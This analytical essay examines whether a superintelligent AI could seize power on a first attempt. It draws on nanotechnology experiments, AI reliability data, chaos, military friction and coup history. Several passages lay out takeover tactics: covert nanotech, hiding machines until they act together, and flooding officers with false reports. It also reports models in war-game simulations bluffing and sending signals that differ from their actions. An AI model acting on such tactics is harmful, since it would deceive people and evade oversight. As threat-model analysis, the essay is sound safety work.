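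One of their calculations shows why they needed to check the outcome. When the crystal pulls away, either the carbon's bond to the tool or its bond to the silicon has to break. Using small model molecules, Cowie and colleagues calculated strengths of 5.200 electronvolts for the bond to the tool and 5.139 for the bond to the silicon, a difference of about 1%. If anything, this suggested that the bond to the silicon would break and the carbon would stay on the tool, but in the experiments the carbon usually stayed on the silicon. A fuller simulation of the whole movement did produce the right result, but the simple comparison could not have established which bond would break.

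Some evidence supports the other side. Blue and colleagues used theory to predict that a stronger bond would change what their tool did, and it worked in all 163 attempts. Outsiders can't tell how many other ideas failed first, because CBN keeps its data private. Still, this is the kind of shortcut Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, where a good explanation replaces a long search.

A superintelligence might also have chosen silicon from the start instead of trying diamond first. Experimentalists already knew that diamond is hard and that they repaired their tips by pushing them into silicon, so somebody who combined those facts could have made that choice. Funding, staffing and gaps in communication between theorists and experimentalists probably account for much of the remaining delay, and an AI would avoid at least some of those problems.

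It would still have to find out which molecules had landed upright and where the surface had defects. Theory could not supply this information, because it differs from one sample to the next. But a computer could take the images and adjust the position without waiting for a person, so these checks need not add years. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that an inventor needs feedback from the physical world than that the feedback must be slow.

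The head of another molecular nanotechnology company expects the work to take years whether a person or a machine does it, partly because no laboratory had the right equipment and preparing the molecules and surfaces would itself take years. CBN has now done some of that preparation, so an AI starting today would have less to do. An AI starting after another decade of human work would have even less.

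### Whether stronger bonds make better machines

Yudkowsky has another argument for expecting nanotechnology to be powerful, which doesn't depend on laboratory progress. He says flesh is weaker than diamond, though both contain carbon, because a structure fails at its weakest point. Strong covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons, hold diamond together in every direction. Proteins are long chains that fold up, and much weaker forces keep them in shape. He compares these forces to static cling, and says that steel beams joined with sticky tape are only as strong as the tape.

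Yudkowsky thinks evolution missed the stronger designs because it can only make small changes that are useful straight away. A wheel and its bearing are useless without each other, so freely rotating parts rarely evolve, but an engineer can design both at once. He concludes that machinery better than biology's is possible, and that a superintelligence could develop it.

The physicist who reviewed the nanofactory project objected that Yudkowsky had sometimes made it sound as if proteins had no covalent bonds. Covalent bonds run along every protein chain, and some proteins also have them between folds. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the points where the structure gives way. A protein engineer in the same discussion thought the static cling comparison was literally wrong but captured something important about how proteins behave.

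The pseudonymous writer bhauth made a more damaging objection in *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*. A material's strength depends largely on how cracks spread through it, and often has little to do with the strength of its bonds. In one set of tests, thin diamond films broke at 230 to 410 megapascals, no better than ordinary structural steel. Spider silk can be stronger than steel of the same thickness, even though it is made of protein. A commenter replied that nanotechnology could arrange a material's structure to stop cracks, so that the bonds would set the limit again. That may be right, but a physicist in a related discussion estimated that the best such material would beat biology's best by less than a factor of ten.

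bhauth also rejects the idea that evolution simply overlooked diamond. Each carbon atom inside a diamond bonds to four others, and attaching the fourth is especially difficult. It takes highly reactive fragments, which bhauth says are impossible to produce without extreme conditions and a container much larger than a microscopic machine. Bone is easier to grow because its ingredients dissolve in water. A commenter who had wondered whether enzymes could make diamond agreed, after hearing about the fourth bond, that it would be very hard. CBN's experiments fit bhauth's account fairly well, since the team used a reactive carbon fragment and controlled it inside a large, cold vacuum system.

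Weak bonds have advantages, too. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, have to change shape to grip a molecule. bhauth argues in *grey goo is unlikely* that they need some weaker bonds to do this, but those bonds also make them fall apart at high temperatures. A machine made entirely of strong bonds could tolerate more heat but would have more trouble releasing things, as the carbon-placing simulations showed.

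None of this rules out machines that are better than biology in some respects. Evolution has not tried everything, and people already make many things that no animal can grow. But the argument from bond strength is only about what could exist. We can't use it to estimate how many prototypes would fail before today's knowledge led to a working machine, or to judge whether a stronger material would give its owner a decisive weapon.

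### Whether the story needs nanotechnology

On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss nanotechnology as one of the technologies an AI might develop. They note that scientists have sometimes foreseen inventions decades or centuries before anyone built them. Yudkowsky often says that his case does not depend on nanotechnology, because an AI that could not use one method would use another.

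Commenters on bhauth's article disagree about whether this answer is good enough. One says that the danger from AI doesn't require nanotechnology. An AI that relied on human chip factories would wait until it no longer needed them, and in a society full of robots it might not have to invent anything to reach that point. Another replies that nanotechnology is "kind of central" to the fast version of the story, because it lets an AI replace the world's supply chains without long experiments or years of construction.

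Readers also disagree about how much the failure of one example should change anyone's mind. Some say it should make no measurable difference, because the example was only an illustration. Others answer that people give their most convincing examples first. If ten of those failed, most of us would become less worried, so the failure of one should make us at least a little less worried.

Doubts about molecular nanotechnology matter less if an AI has many other routes to takeover. If it had ten independent routes, each with a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work would be about 89%, and ruling out one route would lower it only to 87%. With just two routes, ruling out one would lower the chance from 36% to 20%.

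There seem to be many routes to AI takeover in general, so the difficulty of nanotechnology is only a small comfort. But there are far fewer ways for an AI to become independent of human industry within days and without anyone noticing. Robots could replace human workers, but people would see the factories going up. Yudkowsky's own reason for not using pandemics shows that he needs a way for the AI to gain this independence quickly and unnoticed. Nanotechnology is therefore an illustration in the argument that a superintelligence could take over, but close to essential in the argument that it could do so without warning. The commenter who called nanotechnology central adds that this affects what people should do, because the measures that would help against a sudden takeover are almost entirely different from those for a gradual one.

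## How often AI designs and long AI tasks succeed at the first attempt

Nobody can measure how often a superintelligence would get an untried plan right, but existing AI systems have a very uneven record. They do best where they can find and correct a mistake within seconds, and worse where somebody has to run an experiment or use judgement to check the answer.

### Proofs that a computer can check

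On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people announce proofs of this conjecture every year and almost all are wrong. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and no paper.

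The proof was correct. Within a day, dozens of people had compiled the code, according to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two separate tools confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several checkers in different programming languages accepted it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes four further checks, which covered all 175,187 files and found no errors.

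The proof passed its first public inspection, but it was far from a first attempt. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a Quanta Magazine account of months of repeated work, with Alpöge guiding Claude. Lean can also check a small piece of a proof as soon as it is written, so errors can be fixed before work on the next piece begins. Without such corrections, even if each line had only a one-in-a-million chance of containing an error, all 17 million lines would be right about once in 24 million attempts.

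On the same day, another mathematician posted a 940-page, human-written draft proof of the same hypothesis. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it.

Some AI results come from something closer to a single attempt. Torres notes that most of the mathematical results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. But a model can try and abandon many ideas while answering one prompt, and most of the problems OpenAI gave its model led to no released result. A failed attempt in mathematics does no harm beyond using computing time, and the problem can be tried again.

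A more worrying result came on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that tests of models they had not yet released had led each company, independently, to flaws in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The flaws are mathematical, so they were there long before anyone noticed them. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public and that newer "post-quantum" standards do not share the weaknesses. They plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

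This is closer than the Riemann proof to what a hostile AI would want, because it is a new way to attack systems that people depend on. The work also needs no laboratory, so it belongs to the digital route that Luuk leaves out of his argument about slow tests. An AI that controlled its own computers could do such research without ordering equipment or materials that might give it away.

It isn't evidence of first-time success, though. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods and exact timelines, so outsiders cannot tell how many attempts failed. An AI that knew of such a weakness would still have to use it against working systems, whose owners could notice and respond.

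### Designs that a laboratory has to test

In protein design, a computer proposes designs and a laboratory has to test them. Researchers report a hit rate, the share of tested designs that work. For a therapeutic antibody, a protein that attaches to a particular target in the body, "work" usually means only that it does so in a laboratory test. The antibody may still be useless as a medicine, and most drugs that enter human trials fail.

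Chai Discovery reported in 2025 that its Chai-2 model designed new antibodies with a hit rate of about 16%, which it said was more than a hundred times the rate of earlier computational methods. It reported a 68% hit rate for miniproteins, which are smaller and simpler.

Suppose the hit rate is 15%. A single design will then fail 85% of the time. If each design succeeds or fails independently, all 20 designs in a batch will fail only about 4% of the time (0.85²⁰), so the batch will contain at least one success about 96% of the time. A drug company needs only one success, so it can be very happy with a 15% hit rate. An AI with the same skill would be in a much worse position if its plan depended on one untested design.

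Even the 96% is too optimistic in practice. Chai's researchers tried up to 20 designs against each of 52 targets. If the designs had failed independently, nearly every target should have had at least one hit, but only half did. Some targets were apparently so hard that every design failed, while others were fairly easy. More designs of the same kind would probably not have helped much with the hard targets.

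Self-driving labs can also keep trying after a failure. In 2023 a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory described one called the A-Lab, which made new materials from powders and used software to identify the products. Over 17 days it tried 355 recipes for 58 target compounds, or about six per compound. Only 37% of the recipes produced their target, but the team reported that repeated attempts let the lab make 41 of the 58 compounds, or 71%.

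Other chemists later disputed many of these successes, arguing that the software had misidentified products and that none of the materials was new. If they are right, the A-Lab also failed to check its own results reliably. A laboratory that records a failure as a success will stop too early, and an AI working alone would have no outsiders to correct the mistake.

Computer chips are an intermediate case between proofs and proteins, because engineers can simulate a chip in great detail but cannot repair it cheaply once a factory has made it. In a 2024 survey by Siemens and the Wilson Research Group, only 14% of chip projects succeeded with the first version they manufactured. These were mostly human teams with good theory, excellent simulators and a strong financial reason to get it right. We can't infer much from the survey about what a better designer could do, but it shows that many faults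 can get past a good simulation.

### Games without instructions

An AI attempting a takeover would face situations it had not been trained for. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in 2026, tests a related ability. Players get no instructions and have to work out the controls and the goal by exploring. An AI's score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people who are also new to the game.

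When the test came out in March, people could solve all its games, while the leading AI models scored below 1%. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9% for the model of the same name. So it is no longer plausible that AI systems can handle only the kinds of puzzle they have already seen.

However, the games reward fast learning from feedback, and a one-shot invention would have to work with very little feedback. A player can press a button, see what happens and try something else, using only one extra move. The rules also stay the same from one move to the next, and no opponent is trying to stop the player from learning them. GPT-6 Astra's score is good evidence that an AI could get by with fewer tests than people need, but much weaker evidence that it could manage with none.

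### How long a task an AI can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that AI can complete by how long a human expert would need. The AI is usually several times faster. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time, and its 80% time horizon is the length at which METR expects it to succeed 80% of the time. The tasks are mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity problems with clear instructions and automatic scoring, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

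In February 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 14.5 hours and an 80% horizon of about one hour. In early March METR corrected a mistake in its calculations, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) then gave the 50% horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide because the model could already do most of the tasks in the collection.

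METR added much longer tasks in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by then the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months. If this means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is the same as in February, the 80% horizon would be about three hours.

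The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

AI does worse when answers can't be scored automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI for its researchers to use, and the researchers judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The best model came close, however, whereas a year earlier every model had clearly fallen short. The research organisation Epoch AI gave six models some of its own real work, and none met the standard it expects of employees (Hong, *How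 good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

OpenAI's internal figures are also lower than you would expect from METR's chart. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. They complete 79% of tasks that involve checking on training runs, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks that involve the software that runs trained models.

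Naam (2026) compared such figures with estimates based on METR's chart in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam put the 80% horizon on real work at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google, while the chart-based estimates were 33 and 41 times longer. Some of the gap may have other causes. For example, some real tasks may be impossible for anyone, unlike tasks that a person has already completed. But a takeover plan would surely be more like messy work inside a company than a tidy programming problem.

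### Ord's half-life

A one-shot plan needs high reliability, so the length of task that an AI completes half the time is not very informative. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple way to convert the task length at one success rate into the task length at another. He assumed a constant hazard, meaning that the AI has the same small chance of making a mistake that ruins the task in every minute of it, measured by how long the task would take a human. The length at which the AI succeeds half the time is then its half-life, and the chance of success halves with each additional half-life of task length, just as half of a radioactive sample decays in each half-life.

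If *T* is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

*S*(*t*) = (1/2)^(*t*/*T*)

A task twice as long as the 50% horizon would succeed 25% of the time, and one five times as long about 3% of the time. The formula also gives the longest task that an AI could complete with greater reliability:

| Chance of success required | Longest task, as a share of the 50% horizon | With a 50% horizon of 40 hours |
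|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 40 hours |
| 80% | 0.32 | 13 hours |
| 90% | 0.15 | 6 hours |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 35 minutes |

On this model, an AI with a 50% chance of completing a week's work has a 99% chance of success only on jobs of about half an hour or less.

The February estimates don't fit Ord's model well. It predicts an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon, but the 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was only about a fourteenth as long. Mistakes therefore start to appear on much shorter tasks than the model predicts, and the success rate falls more slowly on long ones. For a task four times as long as the 50% horizon, Ord's model gives a 6% chance of success, while a METR-style curve through the two February estimates gives about 32%. Both figures are extrapolations, because METR could not reliably measure anything longer than 16 hours with the tasks it had at the time.

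One reason for the mismatch is that some tasks suit an AI much better than others of the same length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025 with a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A constant hazard would have produced mixed results on nearly all of them.

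Human working time is also an imperfect guide to difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Moving from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

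### Many steps, retries and backups

The same problem is easier to see in a plan with separate steps. If each of *n* steps succeeds independently with probability *p*, they all succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. A plan with 20 steps that each succeed 95% of the time would succeed only 36% of the time. For a 90% chance of completing all 20, each step would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time. The 70% figure for all four stages of the carbon experiment on silicon comes from the same kind of multiplication.

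These sums allow only one attempt at each step, which is often too pessimistic. If an AI could retry each failed step once, and the second attempt also had a 95% chance of success, each step would fail only 0.25% of the time. All 20 steps would then succeed about 95% of the time, compared with about 36% without retries.

Trying again helps only if the AI notices the failure and the failure leaves things roughly as they were. The team that placed carbon on silicon could meet both conditions, because it took an image after each attempt and could usually try again. Similarly, a program that crashes in a test can run again a minute later. METR's researchers thought in 2025 that AI models were managing longer tasks largely because they had become more reliable and better at adapting to their mistakes. Deceiving a person is different, because someone who sees through one lie will be more suspicious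 of the next.

When a retry is impossible, the AI could prepare a backup. Two independent methods that each work 95% of the time give the step the same 99.75% chance of success. The AI could also have three systems work on the same problem and go with the majority answer, as some aircraft computers do, without knowing beforehand which system will be wrong. If each is right 95% of the time and they err independently, the majority is right 99.3% of the time.

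Backups are much less useful when failures have a common cause. The first Ariane 5 rocket, which the European Space Agency launched in June 1996, carried two identical guidance computers in case one failed. Both ran software from the older Ariane 4. The new rocket's faster sideways motion produced a number too large for that software to handle, so the backup computer shut down, and the main one shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second later. The rocket broke up less than a minute after launch.

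To put numbers on this, suppose that each of the 20 steps still fails 5% of the time, but that one percentage point of this comes from a shared cause that would defeat every backup as well:

| Arrangement for each step | Chance that all 20 steps succeed |
|---|---|
| One method | 36% |
| One backup, all failures independent | 95% |
| One backup, 1% chance of a shared failure | 79% |
| Unlimited backups, 1% chance of a shared failure | 82% |

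Adding backups beyond the first gains almost nothing here, because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the shared cause.

GPT-5's results look like this too. If it succeeded half the time on the tasks where its results were mixed, its overall success rate would be 50%. Five attempts at each task would raise the share it solved at least once to only about 66%, and more attempts could not raise it above two thirds, because GPT-5 failed a third of the tasks every time. If its failures were independent, five attempts would raise the share to 97%.

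An AI might try to avoid such errors by having thousands of copies of itself look for flaws in its plan. The copies would catch many careless mistakes, but they would have learned from the same data and would tend to share the same false beliefs. Their agreement would therefore be much weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent experts. An experiment is valuable partly because its result does not depend on what the AI believes.

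### From today's systems to a superintelligence

These rates are changing quickly. If METR's doubling time of 3.6 months held for another year, the time horizon would grow about tenfold, from one working week to ten. Chai-2's antibody hit rate was a hundredfold improvement. Today's failures are therefore poor evidence that a superintelligence would fail at the same things. By definition, it would also be better than the best humans at judgement as well as programming.

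But it would be equally unsafe to assume that the trend on checkable tasks applies to everything else. AI companies have made their models better at mathematics and programming partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens whatever scored well. Newsroom America notes that this is harder to apply where success is not clearly defined or is slow to confirm. Confirming that an unprecedented weapon worked would be slow, and an AI trying to seize the world would have no earlier attempts to score. Skill at either would have to carry over from other work. OpenAI said in September that its systems could now do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, but that people still judged which ideas and results to pursue.

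The figures also don't establish how reliable a superintelligence could become. A 20-step plan has a 36% chance of working if each step is 95% reliable, and a 98% chance if each step is 99.9% reliable. Today's systems reach 99.9% on some short, familiar tasks and fall well below 95% on others. Nobody knows which of these reliability levels a superintelligence's untested inventions would be closer to.

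An AI planning a takeover would also have an advantage that it lacks in METR's tests, because it would choose its own tasks. GPT-5 would have had a perfect record on METR's two-hour tasks if it had attempted only the third that it always got right. A superintelligence that used only steps it trusted could likewise succeed much more often than its average ability would suggest. But it would have to recognise the reliable steps without trying them first, and it would never have tested that judgement on a takeover.

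## Chaos and friction in a coordinated seizure of power

An AI with a working weapon would still have to take control of the world, which nobody has ever practised. The fifth premise of the sceptical argument is that the AI could not practise it either, so the attempt would go wrong. Sceptics have two reasons for expecting this, which people often confuse. One is chaos, the property of some systems that tiny measurement errors grow exponentially, so predictions fail after a short time. The other is friction, the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz's word for the accidents, delays, errors and missing information that make a war plan harder to carry out than expected.

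### Twelve bounces

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, uses an idealised game of pinball to show how chaos would limit even a superintelligence. The table is flat and has three round disks, each 2 cm in radius and 5 cm from its neighbours. The ball never slows down, and the player tries to keep it bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

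Suppose two balls approach a disk of radius *R* on parallel paths a tiny distance *d* apart. Because the disk is curved, they hit its surface at angles that differ by at least *d*/*R*, and bouncing doubles that difference. After they travel a distance *L* to the next disk, they are at least 2*L*/*R* times as far apart as before, which is five times with Heninger's measurements. After *n* bounces, the original error *d* has grown by a factor of at least 5ⁿ.

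An error the width of an atom therefore grows to 2.4 cm in 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody could tell whether the ball would hit the next disk or miss it. Quantum mechanics rules out a much better starting measurement, because measuring the ball's position more precisely would make its speed less certain. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces.

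If *D* is the largest error that a player can tolerate, the number of predictable bounces is

*n* = log(*D*/*d*) / log 5

With *D* at 2 cm, better measurement helps surprisingly little:

| Precision of the first measurement | Predictable bounces |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.2 |
| 1 nanometre | 10.4 |
| 0.1 nanometres (about one atom) | 11.9 |

Measuring 1,000 times more precisely makes it possible to predict only about four more bounces, however precise the original measurement was. A superintelligence with excellent instruments would beat a person at this game, but not by much.

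Heninger notes that professional pinball players catch the ball on the flippers and aim for a ramp that scores well and returns the ball to them, so it spends little time where they can't predict its path.

The limit of 12 bounces also assumes an open-loop plan, in which the player launches the ball and then leaves it alone. If the player could measure the ball's position to within a millimetre after every bounce and nudge it back on course just as accurately, the error would stay at around five millimetres and the game could go on indefinitely. Chaos can even make steering easier, because a small push has a large effect later. In the early 1980s NASA used this effect, and small amounts of leftover fuel, to send an old probe to a comet.

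Many plans don't require exact predictions. AI Impacts points out that the statistics of a chaotic system may stay predictable even when its path does not. A supermarket can't tell when a particular customer will buy bread, but it can forecast the day's sales quite well. Nor is everything about people chaotic. *Chaos in Humans* (AI Impacts, 2023) finds both chaotic and non-chaotic behaviour at every scale, from molecules to societies. But averages are less helpful for a seizure of power, because it happens once and may depend on what a few people do within a few hours.

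*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that chaos can't rule out ambitious plans, because people face the same chaos and have carried out many such plans. This is a good answer to the claim that chaos makes takeover impossible. But chaos could still narrow the gap between two opponents, because better thinking brings little advantage when neither side can predict what will happen next. An AI would do best with a plan that avoided such situations, but a sudden conflict with billions of frightened people is hard to keep predictable.

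### Fifty places at once

In *On War* (1832), Clausewitz, who had fought against Napoleon, wrote that everything in war is very simple but the simplest thing is difficult. His example is a traveller who expects to finish the last two stages of a journey before nightfall, an easy ride on a good road. But the next station has no fresh horses, the country turns hilly, the road gets worse, and by dark he is glad to find any shelter at all. These troubles are ordinary, and an army has many more of them because it consists of individuals, any one of whom can cause a delay.

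A superintelligence would not get tired or frightened, and it could read reports faster than any general. That would remove some of the friction Clausewitz had in mind. The rest comes from the people, machines and roads that an AI would have to use or overcome. To take over, it might have to deal with armies, governments, power companies and communications networks at once, each with its own procedures, faulty equipment and out-of-date records.

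Suppose an AI has to act in 50 places, and each action takes an hour on average. Most take less, but a few take much longer. If the delays are independent and follow an exponential distribution, the average time until the last action is complete is one hour multiplied by

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/50

which comes to about four and a half hours. The first action would be complete after little more than a minute, so people would have over four hours to notice that something was wrong. Adding another 50 places would lengthen the wait by only about 40 minutes. The average delay matters much more. If each action took one second instead of an hour, the last would be complete within about five seconds. Friction is therefore a much bigger problem for a plan that has to move people and equipment than for one that runs entirely on computers.

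Yudkowsky's 2022 scenario avoids the gap by having the machines spread first and then act all at once. Most delays would then happen during preparation, when nobody knows there is anything to look for. But every machine would have to stay hidden and working until the last one was in place.

Clausewitz thought that only experience of war reduces friction. He considered peacetime exercises a weak substitute, but better than none. An AI could run any number of simulated takeovers, but the simulations would include only the kinds of friction it had thought of.

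### What coups show

No one has taken over the world, but coups have often succeeded in individual countries. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, counted 457 attempted coups, of which 227 succeeded. They included only illegal and overt attempts by soldiers or other members of the state's elite to unseat the head of the government, and counted an attempt as a success if the plotters held power for at least seven days. They still update the data, and announced in August 2026 that substantial revisions were coming.

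Coup plotters can rarely rehearse in full and usually get only one try, yet 49.7% of attempts succeed. This weakens the sceptics' case, because the rate would be far lower if friction reliably wrecked such operations.

The figure overstates plotters' chances, however. Powell and Thyne left out plots and rumours because they are hard to verify and governments sometimes invent them. They excluded 167 reported coups, mostly of this kind, because nobody had openly tried to take power. If all of those were real plots that failed, the success rate would fall to about 36%, and counting unreported plots would lower it further. Plotters also tend to act only when they think they can win, so the rate does not apply to an attempt at a random moment.

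A coup is also a much smaller task than a world takeover. The plotters already belong to the state, and most of its institutions carry on working for whoever is in charge. Albrecht et al., who compiled data on coups from 1950 to 2017, find that those led from the top of the military succeed much more often than those led from the lower and middle ranks. An AI that people had already put in charge of important systems would be in a position like a general's, but one that had escaped from a laboratory would have no rank. Either would also need to hold power for much longer than a week.

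In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh tried to explain why some coups succeed. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains that he saw a coup as a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what they expect the others to do. He rejected the usual comparisons with a battle, which the stronger side wins, and an election, which the more popular side wins.

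Suppose a coup succeeds if at least 50 of 100 officers join it, and each officer cares only about ending up on the winning side. An officer who expects 50 others to join will join too, and one who expects only ten will stay loyal. Either expectation comes true if every officer shares it. The same officers, with the same weapons and opinions, could therefore produce a quick victory or a complete failure. Singh calls creating the right expectation "making a fact", as Sutton (2016) notes in a review of the book. Plotters traditionally do this by seizing the main radio station and announcing that they have already won.

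The historian Danny Orbach (2017) thinks the theory is broadly right. In *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, he recounts Singh's example of the Soviet coup of August 1991. The plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but the supporters convinced the public and the army that soldiers were deserting the coup in large numbers. The plotters began to doubt that their troops would obey, called off an attack on the parliament, and soon lost.

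Controlling the news is not always enough for a coup to succeed. In Turkey in 2016, plotters took over a major television station, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's iPhone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* criticises Singh on similar grounds. In one of Singh's own cases, the plot collapsed because loyal mid-level officers arrested the plotters, which seems to reflect loyalty more than expectations.

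If Singh is right, an AI with great persuasive ability could do very well, because it would only need to convince people that everyone else was giving in. It could imitate voices, flood the news with false reports and send each officer a different message. But officers would have much less reason to join an AI than to join human plotters. An officer who picks the winning side in a coup can expect to keep his job under the new government, while a machine might have no use for him. The AI would probably have to hide behind human leaders or control enough force of its own that nobody's choice of sides mattered.

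### A rehearsed strike and a failed plot

Israel's air strikes on Egypt on 5 June 1967 show how well a surprise attack can go. Israel had about 200 combat aircraft, while its Arab opponents had about 600. According to The National Interest's *How Israel's Air Force Really Won the Six-Day War*, the Israelis had spent several years planning and practising the attack. Their pilots flew repeatedly against mock Egyptian airfields in the Negev desert while intelligence officers studied the real ones. On the day, all but 12 of their aircraft took off, flying low through gaps in the radar cover and approaching mostly from the sea. *Operation Focus*, an account on a University of Michigan website, reports that they destroyed 80% of Egypt's bombers and 55% of its fighters on the first day, and that Israel lost 19 planes.

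The German officers who tried to overthrow Hitler on 20 July 1944 had much worse luck. They planned to kill him with a bomb and then use the Reserve Army to take control of Berlin, under an existing emergency plan called Valkyrie. Colonel Claus von Stauffenberg brought two explosive charges to Hitler's headquarters, but someone interrupted him while he was preparing them and he took only one into the meeting. The meeting was in a wooden hut with open windows, which let out much of the blast. Another officer had probably pushed the briefcase holding the bomb behind a heavy table support. Hitler survived with minor injuries.

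The conspirators in Berlin then lost about three hours because they were not sure Hitler was dead. They had good reason to hesitate, because five days earlier they had sent out the first Valkyrie orders before an attempt that Stauffenberg called off. They had escaped discovery by pretending the orders were an exercise, and they could not use that excuse again.

Orbach writes that in the early afternoon of 20 July, many officers believed the conspirators' claim that the whole army was with them. But the plotters failed to take the radio stations, and after Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, announced that Hitler was alive, even the plotters' supporters began to desert. This fits Singh's theory, but Orbach also uses it to argue that ideology matters more than Singh allows. Both sides assumed that German soldiers would not turn against Hitler while he lived, so claims of universal support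 could not save the coup once people knew he had survived.

Both operations used familiar equipment. The Israelis could practise openly, with their own pilots, on a task that hardly depended on anyone changing sides. The German conspirators depended on thousands of people who did not know about the plot, and when they tried part of it in advance, they made their position worse. Two cases can't show how much of the difference came from rehearsal, and the Israeli strike did not have to bring down Egypt's government. But the cases suggest which parts of a takeover an AI could prepare for. It could practise the technical parts on copies of the systems it meant to attack, as the Israeli pilots did on mock airfields. It would find it much harder to learn how generals, ministers and the public would react.

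### Correcting the plan as it runs

A superintelligence would not need to foresee everything if it could adjust faster than people could respond. Such speed would have helped the conspirators in Berlin, who had to win over commanders by telephone and teleprinter. An AI could talk to every wavering officer at once. Speed helps less when an adjustment requires a vehicle, a repair or somebody's consent.

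A planner that gets feedback may still fail to understand it. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Payne scored the actions on a scale from −95, for complete surrender, to 1,000, for all-out nuclear war.

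The models were fairly good strategists. They bluffed, built reputations and wrote perceptive descriptions of each other. In games without a deadline, Claude's predictions were wrong by an average of 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Claude won all of these games against the other two models, and GPT-5.2 lost all of its own.

GPT-5.2 had a reputation for restraint, but in games with a deadline it became far more aggressive as time ran out, and it won 75% of those games. Its opponents did not adjust quickly enough. In one 12-turn game, Claude had a commanding lead on turn 11 and thought GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. In another game, Gemini noted that its opponent's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real attack, but still predicted restraint.

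Payne also added friction by giving the simulation a small chance each turn of replacing a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one. Only the affected model was told that this was an accident. Such accidents occurred in 86% of the games. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident had replaced a less extreme choice.

These models are well behind today's best, and 21 games between AIs are weak evidence about how an AI would handle people. Payne set the rate of accidents, so it isn't an estimate of how often they happen in the real world. The games do show that an AI can receive new information on every turn, describe the danger correctly and still expect its opponent to behave as before. People facing a takeover would be under more pressure than ever before, so their past behaviour could be a similarly poor guide. A superintelligence might make this mistake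 much less often.

### Copies with the same goal

Human conspirators have to worry that one of them will panic, talk or change sides. Many copies of one AI might not have this problem. If they all had the same goal, none would gain by deserting, and the AI could run as many copies as its computers allowed. Such loyalty and numbers would have been an enormous advantage to the German officers who tried to overthrow Hitler in 1944.

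Two copies of the same model are not necessarily on the same side. In Payne's simulation, each model also played against itself. Two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by turn 4, and one had beaten the other by turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signaling. Payne had told the copies to lead opposing countries, so this is only weak evidence about whether copies would work together. Still, it shows that what a current model tries to achieve depends heavily on its instructions, and copies with different jobs might not agree for long.

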